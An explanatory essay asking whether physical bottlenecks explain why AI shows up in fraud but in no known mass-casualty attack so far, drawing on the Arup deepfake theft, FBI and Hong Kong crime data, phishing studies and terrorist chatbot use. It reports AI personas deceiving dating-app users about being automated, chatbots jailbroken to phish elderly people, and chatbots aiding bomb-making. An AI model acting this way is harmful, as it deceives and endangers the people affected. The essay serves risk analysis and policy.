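# AI-enabled fraud, the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks, and what the gap shows about physical bottlenecks

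## The two records and the argument built on them

Generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, speech, images and computer code on request, came into wide public use at the end of 2022. Within a few years, criminals were using it to clone voices, impersonate people on video calls and write phishing messages, the emails and texts that trick people into handing over money or passwords. No known mass-casualty attack has depended on AI in that time, although developers, governments and many researchers count such attacks among its most serious dangers.

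One way to explain the contrast is that fraud happens on screens and mass killing does not. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Criminals adopt AI quickly where it helps them.
2. They did so in fraud, which is almost wholly digital.
3. No mass-casualty attack has depended on AI.
4. The main difference between fraud and a mass-casualty attack is physical work.
5. So physical work is what limits catastrophic misuse.

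Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or far beyond it. If step 5 is right, governments improve safety more by monitoring laboratory supplies and explosive ingredients than by monitoring chatbots, and they should worry more about better robot arms than about models that know more virology.

### The terms

A crime is *AI-enabled* if AI mattered to the outcome. The 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup qualifies because an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the colleagues were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Using AI in the course of a crime is not enough, and it can be hard to tell whether the AI mattered. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used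 ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding establishes that the cell used AI, but not whether the bomb would have gone off anyway if the cell had used a search engine instead. In any larger attack of the same kind, premise 3 would depend on whether the attack could have happened without AI.

A *mass-casualty attack* is an attack outside open warfare that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, such as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168. The threshold is a convention, and a lower one would include many more attacks.

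A *physical bottleneck* is a step that advice or software cannot carry out because it needs materials, equipment, hands-on skill or physical presence. Growing bacteria is an example, because someone has to fill the flask and keep it sterile, however good the instructions are. *Model safeguards* are measures AI developers take against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, banning accounts and running classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. A familiar example is a chatbot refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent.

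*Demand* is the number of people who want to commit a given crime and would act on that desire. Someone who posts violent fantasies but never takes a step towards carrying them out doesn't count. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available, such as web search. If 30% of novices finish a laboratory task with a chatbot and 20% finish it with a search engine alone, the uplift is ten percentage points.

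### Four readings of the gap

The gap has several possible explanations, and physical limits are only one. It may be that AI supplies advice and text, while an attacker's main obstacles are materials, equipment and manual skill. Another possibility is that developers' safeguards block the help a mass murderer would need but do not, or cannot, block the help a fraudster needs. A third is that very few people want to kill on this scale, with or without AI. It may also be too early to tell, since such attacks were rare before AI and capable models are recent.

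Many specialists are not reassured by the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks so far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

All four readings can be partly true, because several factors together determine how many attacks to expect. Let N be the number of people in a year who would attempt a mass-casualty attack, h the share of them who get help that matters from AI despite the safeguards, and w the share of those who then complete the physical work. The expected number of AI-enabled attacks a year is N × h × w. With invented values of 100, one tenth and one tenth, that is one attack a year. If any one of the three were ten times smaller, it would be one a decade. A few years without an attack would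 then be unsurprising, and wouldn't show which factor was small.

Real estimates have the same structure. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing such models, once they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. It adds that the figure depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. The estimate therefore rests partly on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack.

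The factors are also not independent. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera why biological attacks are so rare. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are also bad weapons, because an attacker cannot time or aim a virus and cannot vaccinate a home population without revealing the plan. For nearly any purpose, a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. A would-be attacker who chooses a rifle because the laboratory work looks too hard has been deterred by a physical bottleneck, but will appear in the record as a lack of demand for biological weapons.

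### Why premise 4 matters most

Premises 1 to 3 are fairly easy to grant, with some reservations. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because one can explain AI's absence from any crime by saying that AI did not help there. Fraud is not quite entirely digital, since someone has to move the stolen money, often through bank accounts held by recruited go-betweens. Premise 3 describes outcomes, not intentions. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

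The rest of the argument depends on premise 4. The inference from it resembles the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which says that if two cases are alike in every respect but one and their outcomes differ, that one difference is the cause or part of it. But fraud and mass murder differ in at least six respects, so they don't meet the method's condition.

| Respect | Fraud | Mass-casualty attack | Explanation it fits |
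|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Little, chiefly moving the money | Materials, equipment, presence at the target | Physical limits |
| Protection by developers | Weak, because a scam email looks like ordinary mail | Stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for guns and explosives | Safeguards |
| Motive | Money | Ideology, revenge or notoriety, seldom profit | Few attackers |
| Number of offenders | Large | Very small | Few attackers |
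| Tolerance of failure | High: most attempts can fail | Low: one failure can end in arrest or death | Too early, if models are growing more reliable |
| Frequency before AI | Constant | Rare | Too early |

Fraud is profitable. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, according to the FBI figure in CTV News' *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem, people are*. A gang can reinvest some of that money in better tools, while nothing comparable finances mass murder by individuals.

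The difference in protection is easier to overlook, because part of it comes from the requests themselves. As the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, so a safeguard inside the model has little to work with. A request for help growing a dangerous pathogen is far more often recognizable as harmful. Developers have also focused their effort on biological risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities in this field. The absence of AI-enabled biological attacks is therefore what one would expect if either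 physical work were the limit or the safeguards worked.

That protection is uneven, which may eventually help to tell the two apart. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, complains in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that the leading American laboratories have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and done far less about conventional ones, although terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. If safeguards explained the whole gap, AI-enabled bombings should be much more common than AI-enabled biological or chemical attacks.

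A task's low tolerance for failure can look like a physical limit. Suppose a chatbot's advice is right 80% of the time. The errors barely affect a phisher, but someone following the advice through 20 steps that must all succeed would finish only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20). At 99% reliability, they would finish about 82% of the time. Attackers who can spot a failed step and repeat it will do better than this, and real steps are not independent. Still, people can fail at a project for years because the advice is slightly unreliable, then succeed once the advice improves, without any change in the materials or equipment.

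### What the International AI Safety Report makes of the two harms

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most authoritative review to cover both harms. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. The report identifies different kinds of gaps for each harm.

Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that scammers use voice clones and deepfakes. Victims range from executives who authorised transfers of millions to ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a supposed relative. Bengio and colleagues also judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfake attacks, and they cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But nobody has systematic figures on how common or severe these crimes are. Most of the evidence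 comes from incident databases, and victims, including companies, often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Monthly incidents involving AI-generated content in the OECD's database have risen steeply since 2021, but that count includes deepfake pornography as well as fraud, and it can grow because people are paying more attention.

There are many measurements of what AI models can do in areas relevant to biological weapons, but very little evidence on what those capabilities mean for the risk of an attack. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard to turn such a score into an estimate of risk. First, an attacker still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Second, a realistic study of how much AI helps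 people make weapons could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers test people on harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and much of the remaining evidence is classified.

Results from those stand-ins are mixed. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants, who may not have been representative. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did on tasks resembling those needed to acquire a biological weapon.

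This supports premise 2 as a claim that AI-enabled fraud happens, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much there is. It gives less support to premise 4, because Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree. They attribute to "some experts" the view that material barriers still hold novices back, and to others the view that AI already makes such weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does.

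### Who has argued this in print

Nobody appears to have published the argument in its full five-step form. People make parts of it, and critics have answered those parts.

Narayanan and Kapoor come nearest to this argument, but their essay treats phishing and biological weapons as parallel cases without contrasting them. They recommend email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing, and checks at procurement and screening against biological weapons. Both sets of defences are downstream of the model, where the attacker has to act. It follows that physical steps are good places to stop someone, but the essay does not address whether those steps are what has stopped people so far.

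Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is closer to premise 4. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they grant that AI may lower some information barriers, but answer that a biological attack still depends on procuring materials, on specialised equipment and on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. They also point out that their best-known thesis, that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations adopt it slowly, does not apply to an attacker, who has no organisation to reform. They ask governments to spend heavily on screening and on tracking dangerous materials, which suggests that they do not think the existing physical barriers are sufficient.

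The replies object to different steps. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, answers the first essay by predicting that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, after which any list of things it cannot do will be out of date. This challenges step 5 as a forecast but leaves open whether physical work explains the record so far.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) question how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success suggests that hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than premise 4 requires. He still had to obtain the chemicals, so the case doesn't show that supply is a weaker barrier too.

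Brobst makes the most awkward point, that physical work and information are hard to separate. The Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people; the Boston Marathon bombers of 2013, working from instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine, killed five by Brobst's count. Both pairs of men obtained materials, built devices and took them to a target. Brobst attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Oklahoma City bombers had military training as well as manuals, and had learned some of what they knew through hands-on practice.

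## How far AI has spread in fraud

Premise 2 is that criminals quickly adopted AI for fraud and that fraud is almost entirely digital. The theft from Arup is probably the best-known supporting case, but most of its steps didn't need AI.

### The Arup theft

In January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned confidential transactions and invited the employee to a group video meeting. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicion aside. This was presumably largely because the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues.

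According to The Standard, the supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions about investments and transfers, then ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters kept pressing the employee by WhatsApp and email. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office, and the police received a report on 29 January.

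The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes the whole conference as a recording. The employee and the fraudster never interacted during it, and the fraudster made an excuse to leave and continued by instant message. Police said the fraudsters had taken public video and audio of the executives from YouTube and used deepfake software to imitate them, Hong Kong Free Press reported.

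A recording can pass for a live meeting only if nobody asks it a question. Tyler Chan, a senior police inspector, told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that scammers exploit this by claiming to be busy and leaving as soon as they have given their orders. The theft still counts as AI-enabled, because without the familiar faces the employee might well have remained suspicious. But the basic scheme is older than deepfakes. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to make a payment, often using only email. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts that year's losses from this type of fraud at $3.05 billion. Of the 24,768 complaints about it, 135 mentioned AI.

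### Which stages AI makes cheaper

An online fraud usually has five stages, and AI lowers the cost of the first three much more than the cost of the last two.

| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What still takes people or physical presence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Researching people and companies from public information | Very little |
| Contact | Writing and translating messages, each worded differently | Very little, though senders need phone numbers and accounts that providers have not blocked |
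| Persuasion | Long text conversations, cloned voices, faked video | Live video calls, in some schemes |
| Payment | Answering the victim's questions, faking some identity checks | The victim's own action; couriers who collect cash or gold |
| Laundering | Little so far | People who lend their bank accounts or withdraw cash |

Police in Hong Kong think criminals have become better at using AI for the first stage of fraud, picking out rich targets. Kong, in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*, reports that they offered this as the reason losses from technology crime were 18% higher in the first seven months of 2025, despite fewer cases. They may be right, but a few very large thefts would have the same effect on the totals.

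It is easier to see how AI reduces the work of contacting victims. The FBI describes investment fraudsters using it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a ring, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate job offers in languages including Swahili and Haitian Creole, which used to require a speaker of each language. The offers promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts, and recruits later had to pay to collect their supposed earnings. AI also makes some of the defence easier. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as fraudsters use it to run them.

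Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the most detailed case of AI used for persuasion. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, run on its model Claude, in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The conversations came to roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person. Users had a limited quota of messages and matches and bought coins to refill it, so the studio earned money by keeping them talking. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Separate software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

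About a quarter of the profiles in the feed belonged to workers whom the studio paid by the message, call and follow. They did what Claude could not, chiefly live video calls and following users back on social media. For each message they received, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Fraudsters can fake some live video, but this studio presumably found people cheaper or more convincing when a user wanted proof.

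Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical, and it gives no figure for users' losses. The scheme also avoided the usual difficulty of getting victims to pay, because they were buying coins in an app, which feels much more ordinary than wiring savings to a stranger.

Older schemes still use a lot of labour at the same stage. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which a new online friend gradually persuades the victim to invest on a fake trading platform, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes most of it to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the conversations. This suggests that chatbots have not yet made persuasion almost free, since the gangs would then have less reason to hold people captive. But it is weak evidence, because captives can use chatbots too and a gang that pays no wages saves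 little by automating.

Moving the money remains the most physical part of fraud. In 2025, the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold or cash from victims in person, with losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 per complaint. Another 13,460 complaints involved cryptocurrency kiosks, which convert a victim's cash into cryptocurrency and send it on. Kiosk losses rose 58% in a year to $389 million, and people over 60 lost about two thirds of that.

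Fraud by bank transfer also needs helpers, because someone has to hold the accounts that receive the money, such as the five in the Arup case. Hong Kong calls these stooge accounts, and elsewhere the people who lend them are known as money mules. According to the Hong Kong government, about 70% of the 2,532 people the city's police arrested in early 2025 held such accounts. Mules are easy to catch because the accounts can be traced directly to them, but gangs evidently have no trouble finding more.

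Authorities can also intervene at the payment stage. Hong Kong police look for people who seem to be paying scammers and persuade them to stop. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ3*, this scheme stopped 7,987 frauds and saved more than HK$780 million between May 2023 and March 2026. Fraudsters took about HK$8.1 billion in 2025 alone, so the scheme prevents only a small share of losses.

AI may eventually reduce the need for money mules. In the first deepfake case that Hong Kong police solved, a gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans. The case involved only HK$200,000 over about ten months, and police arrested nine people. Fraudsters could use the same method to open bank accounts in the names of people who know nothing about it.

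### Controlled tests of phishing and cloned voices

Case reports can't tell us whether AI makes a fraud more likely to succeed. Experiments can, at least for the early stages.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. Emails that human experts tailored to each recipient drew clicks from 54%. An AI system that researched each recipient online and wrote the email without help also reached 54%, and it reached 56% when a person checked its work. The profiles the system compiled were accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

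With about 25 people in each group, the higher rates each have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. The gap between tailored and generic emails is far too large to be chance, but although AI and the experts tied, either could be considerably more effective. AI mainly saves labour. Someone used to have to tailor each email by hand, so fraudsters reserved tailoring for valuable targets. The system in this experiment ran on models from 2024, and current ones can presumably do the research and writing at least as well.

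Heiding and Lermen then worked with the news agency Reuters to test phishing emails on older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that 11% of 108 senior volunteers clicked in response to emails written by chatbots. This shows that such emails can work, but no group received emails written by people, so the test can't show whether the chatbots' emails work better. *Number of phishing cases drops in Hong Kong* (Wong, 2026) describes an exercise across hundreds of organisations in which 13% of employees clicked a test link, and nearly half of those submitted personal data. The populations and emails differ too much for a proper comparison, but 11% is an ordinary result for a phishing email and close to what the generic messages achieved in 2024.

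*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, is the source of the 80% figure in the *International AI Safety Report*. The figure comes from a task in which listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker and judged whether the two clips were of the same person. In another task, listeners heard a single clip and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised AI voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

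The FBI's figure for losses to AI-related "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble, is a little over $5 million for 2025. This is less than one would expect, because real victims are probably worse at detecting cloned voices than listeners in a study, who know that some of the voices are fake. Victims have no such warning and are under pressure to act. Many may never report the call or realise that the voice was a clone. Imitating the voice may also never have been the difficult part. The fraudster still needs a recording of the right relative, the right phone number and a way to collect the money, and a frightened listener may not have needed an accurate voice to be deceived.

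### Is AI-enabled fraud growing fast?

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them that year, or 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The AI-related share of losses is nearly twice the AI-related share of complaints, mostly because of the mix of crimes. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and its victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI. Investment complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $145,000 in losses, against about $118,000 for all investment complaints. This modest difference could mean that AI makes each fraud more lucrative, but it could equally arise because fraudsters use AI on richer victims or because people who lose more describe the crime more fully.

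The count probably misses some cases, because victims who never suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention one. The FBI infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, since investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion. But the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't prove this, because it would also appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. The gap does give a sense of how uncertain the count is. If every investment fraud in 2025 had involved AI, the AI share of all losses would be about 43% instead of 4.3%.

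The count also includes complaints that are not about AI-enabled fraud. The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence as "AI related". Someone who lost money on shares in a fictitious AI company would qualify, even if the fraudster never used AI. The label also covers crimes other than fraud, including 763 complaints of harassment or stalking and 95 threats of violence. The FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints, leaving about 40% of the AI-related total with no crime type given.

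The FBI has no AI figures from earlier years to compare with this one, so it can't show a trend. The bureau's totals for all internet crime go back further. Reported losses rose 64% in 2021, from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion, and 49% in 2022, to $10.3 billion. Over the next three years, with chatbots in wide use, they rose 21%, 33% and 26%. The last two increases were the largest of the five in dollars, at more than $4 billion each, but losses grew at a faster rate before chatbots were widely used. This doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, because the pandemic pushed much of life online in the earlier years and a cryptocurrency boom made payments easier to steal. But the rise in American losses can't be used as evidence of AI's effect.

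Hong Kong offers better evidence because its police have counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023. The general figures come from three Hong Kong Legislative Council papers. *Work Related to Safeguarding and Promoting Information Security* (2024) covers 2022 and 2023, *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2025) covers 2024, and the 2026 paper of the same name covers the period since.

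| Period | Technology crimes in Hong Kong | Losses (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22,797 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 34,112 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 33,903 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 31,571 | 6.3 |
| January–May 2026 | 11,565 | 2.1 |

The details of the 50% jump in cases in 2023, the first full year of public chatbots, don't fit an AI crime wave. Police began counting phishing scams as a separate technology crime that year, and the new category contributed 4,322 cases. Unauthorised access to online accounts, mostly the hijacking of messaging apps, added nearly 3,300 more. Together these could explain about two thirds of the rise. The number of cases has drifted down since then, and in the first five months of 2026 cases were 14% lower and losses 17% lower than a year earlier.

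Phishing has risen and fallen in ways that a steadily spreading technology would not explain. Wong reports that cases fell by 60% in 2025 while losses doubled to HK$110 million. The police then recorded 1,009 cases in the first five months of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025.

By the end of May 2024 the police knew of only three deepfake cases since the start of 2023. One was the loan gang, and the other two were video-meeting frauds. The first of these was the Arup theft. In the second, in May 2024, a fake finance chief held a call of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a trading company and obtained almost HK$4 million. Police had also found 21 deepfake clips online that impersonated officials or celebrities, but had no report of anyone losing money as a direct result.

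The legislator who asked for these numbers had cited a study reporting that deepfake scams in the city had increased tenfold in a year. The study and the police figures can both be right if they count different things. Companies that sell identity checks record every attempt to fool their software, successful or not, and can report a tenfold rise when the starting number is very small. They also have a commercial reason to emphasize the increase. Police figures omit attempts that nobody reports, but they come much closer to counting victims.

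Larger cases followed. In October 2024, police arrested 27 people over a dating and cryptocurrency ring that had used deepfakes to take more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong government. The biggest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025 also used a deepfake. Fraudsters impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to police in The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025). So far, deepfakes have not become a major form of fraud in the city, although Raymond Siu, while he was police commissioner, told the South China Morning Post that they were likely to be the next one. Police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026.

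A count of zero may partly reflect how police classify crimes. When asked how many blackmail cases had involved AI, the Hong Kong government replied in *LCQ11* that police keep no such breakdown because AI is only one of the tools a blackmailer can use. For the same reason, police will have recorded some frauds involving AI under other categories. But a fake video meeting that costs a company millions is hard to overlook, so police would have noticed if such cases had become common.

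Deepfakes have produced a few very large losses in Hong Kong. Lo (2024) reports that online fraud cases rose by less than 1% in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37%, or about HK$590 million. A police insider attributed part of the increase in losses to two deepfake scams. If these were the Arup theft and the one in May, they account for about a third of the increase.

The most quoted forecast is weaker evidence than any of these figures. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure nearly equals the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so it can't be a measure of AI-enabled fraud. The projection is better read as a guess about how fast fraud in general will grow than as a forecast of AI-enabled losses, which a 2025 count put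 at $893 million.

### How much of the premise survives

Criminals took up AI early. The Hong Kong loan gang was swapping faces in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and by 2026 a single studio could run thousands of fake personas that chatted around the clock. AI-enabled fraud can be very costly, but the evidence does not support the claim that AI has transformed fraud as a whole. The best official figure for AI's share of fraud is a few per cent, which could be far too high or far too low, and neither the American nor the Hong Kong totals show a break in trend that AI would explain.

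Fraud has physical bottlenecks of its own, and gangs get past them with couriers, mules and forced labourers. They can do this because the proceeds cover the cost and most of the helpers need no special skill. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack has no such income to hire with, and a recruit who understood the purpose might go to the police. Whether physical work stops a crime may therefore depend as much on money and willing accomplices as on the work itself.

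AI's small share of complaints also makes the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks less surprising. Fraud suits AI about as well as any crime could, yet only 2.2% of American internet crime complaints mention AI. Suppose the world had 20 mass-casualty attacks a year, a number chosen only for illustration, and AI mattered in the same proportion of them. We would then expect one AI-enabled attack roughly every two years, even if physical work were no more of an obstacle to mass killing than to fraud.

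## How violent people have used AI so far

Premise 3 is that no mass-casualty attack has depended on AI. Violent people have still used AI to prepare attacks in several countries, and some of those attacks killed people.

### Counting the cases

ICCT analysed twelve plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI chatbots helped with preparation. It left out propaganda, for which many extremists already use AI. Its opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning, but have disclosed few details.

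Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report a notable rise in plotters' use of AI during the year. In their database of that year's cases, people used AI to learn about subjects from avoiding detection to explosives, to generate images of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation with it.

Some of that rise probably reflects ordinary habits. Wells (2025) argues in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that many people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine, so chat logs will appear in more terrorism cases even if chatbots help suspects no more than search engines did. Investigators found search histories on suspects' computers for years without describing the attacks as search-enabled.

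Neither database can show whether AI makes a plot more likely to succeed, because both contain only plots that involved AI, with no others for comparison. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025 and that about half failed or were stopped by police. If plotters who used AI succeeded much more often, that would suggest the AI was helping, but a dozen cases are too few to reveal any but a very large difference.

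The counts cast some doubt on whether terrorists have been slow to adopt AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were 200 plots in Europe and North America in the period ICCT covers. Twelve would be 6% of them, compared with the 2.2% of American internet crime complaints that mention AI. The comparison is skewed because detectives search a terrorism suspect's devices, while a fraud victim rarely knows what software the fraudster used. Still, Wells's judgment that terrorists were adopting AI more slowly than organised criminals dates from September 2025 and may no longer hold.

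Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a larger count of more than 30 public cases, up to 1 July 2026, in which terrorists, other extremists or people planning mass violence got practical help from AI. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, a little over two per case and far fewer than in the Oklahoma City bombing. The figure covers everyone who died in these attacks, including those who would have died even if the attacker had not used AI.

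### Did AI make a difference?

On 1 January 2025 a man killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, causing only minor injuries to bystanders. According to Breaking Defense, law enforcement called it the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The man was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces and presumably knew more about explosives than most people, so there is little reason to think he needed ChatGPT.

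Wells similarly found no public case in which AI gave an attacker a capability that would have been hard to get another way. He considered this case and two others from 2025. In Finland, a 16-year-old used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for an attack in which he stabbed three girls at his school. In New York, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks told police he had "used AI" to help make it. In at least two of the three cases, Wells also doubts that the act was terrorism.

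The New Orleans attack, on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, did far more harm, killing 14 people and wounding dozens on Bourbon Street. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) lists it among three high-profile incidents involving AI because the attacker had used smart glasses with AI features in his preparations. But any camera would have worked for scouting the street. If a few dozen more people had been seriously hurt, this would have been a mass-casualty attack with a link to AI, and premise 3 would still have been true.

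The school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 raises the separate issue of missed warnings. The 18-year-old attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the province plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. That complaint could be justified even if the chatbot contributed nothing to the attack. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, over two shootings whose alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them.

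A chatbot may also affect whether someone attacks at all. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that AI can validate a person's grievances and encourage what they already believe. In the formula N × h × w, this would increase N, the number of people who attempt an attack, without making the physical work easier. Someone with access to a gun may need no technical help. The chatbot's effect would be very hard to prove in any one case, because an attacker who found encouragement in a chatbot might otherwise have found it in a forum.

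Specialists disagree about how much practical help from AI matters. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily, and that AI is unlikely to make an attack more successful. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but does not expect many more attacks overall. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most of the information, but thinks a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from a manual. A reader cannot ask a manual why a step went wrong. Hadley's argument is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from an insurgency, and none of the lone-attacker cases supports it well.

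### Boko Haram

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the results of 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Both main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers linked to Islamic State visited the camps of one faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The factions also set up dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

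The former members thought AI had helped them. One said the group's bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI. Another recalled sending 200 fighters into an attack and losing 60, then learning with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If these accounts are right, AI affected the outcome of some attacks, and those attacks were AI-enabled even if the group could have carried out weaker versions without it.

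The improvements have other possible explanations. Islamic State had been passing weapons skills and battlefield tactics to its affiliates long before chatbots existed, and visitors who came to teach prompting may have taught other things too. A commander who had just lost 60 men might also have decided without AI to send fewer next time. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Juelich does claim, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that several improvements together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, which no single improvement would have allowed. But it is unclear whether the group could have made enough of those improvements without AI.

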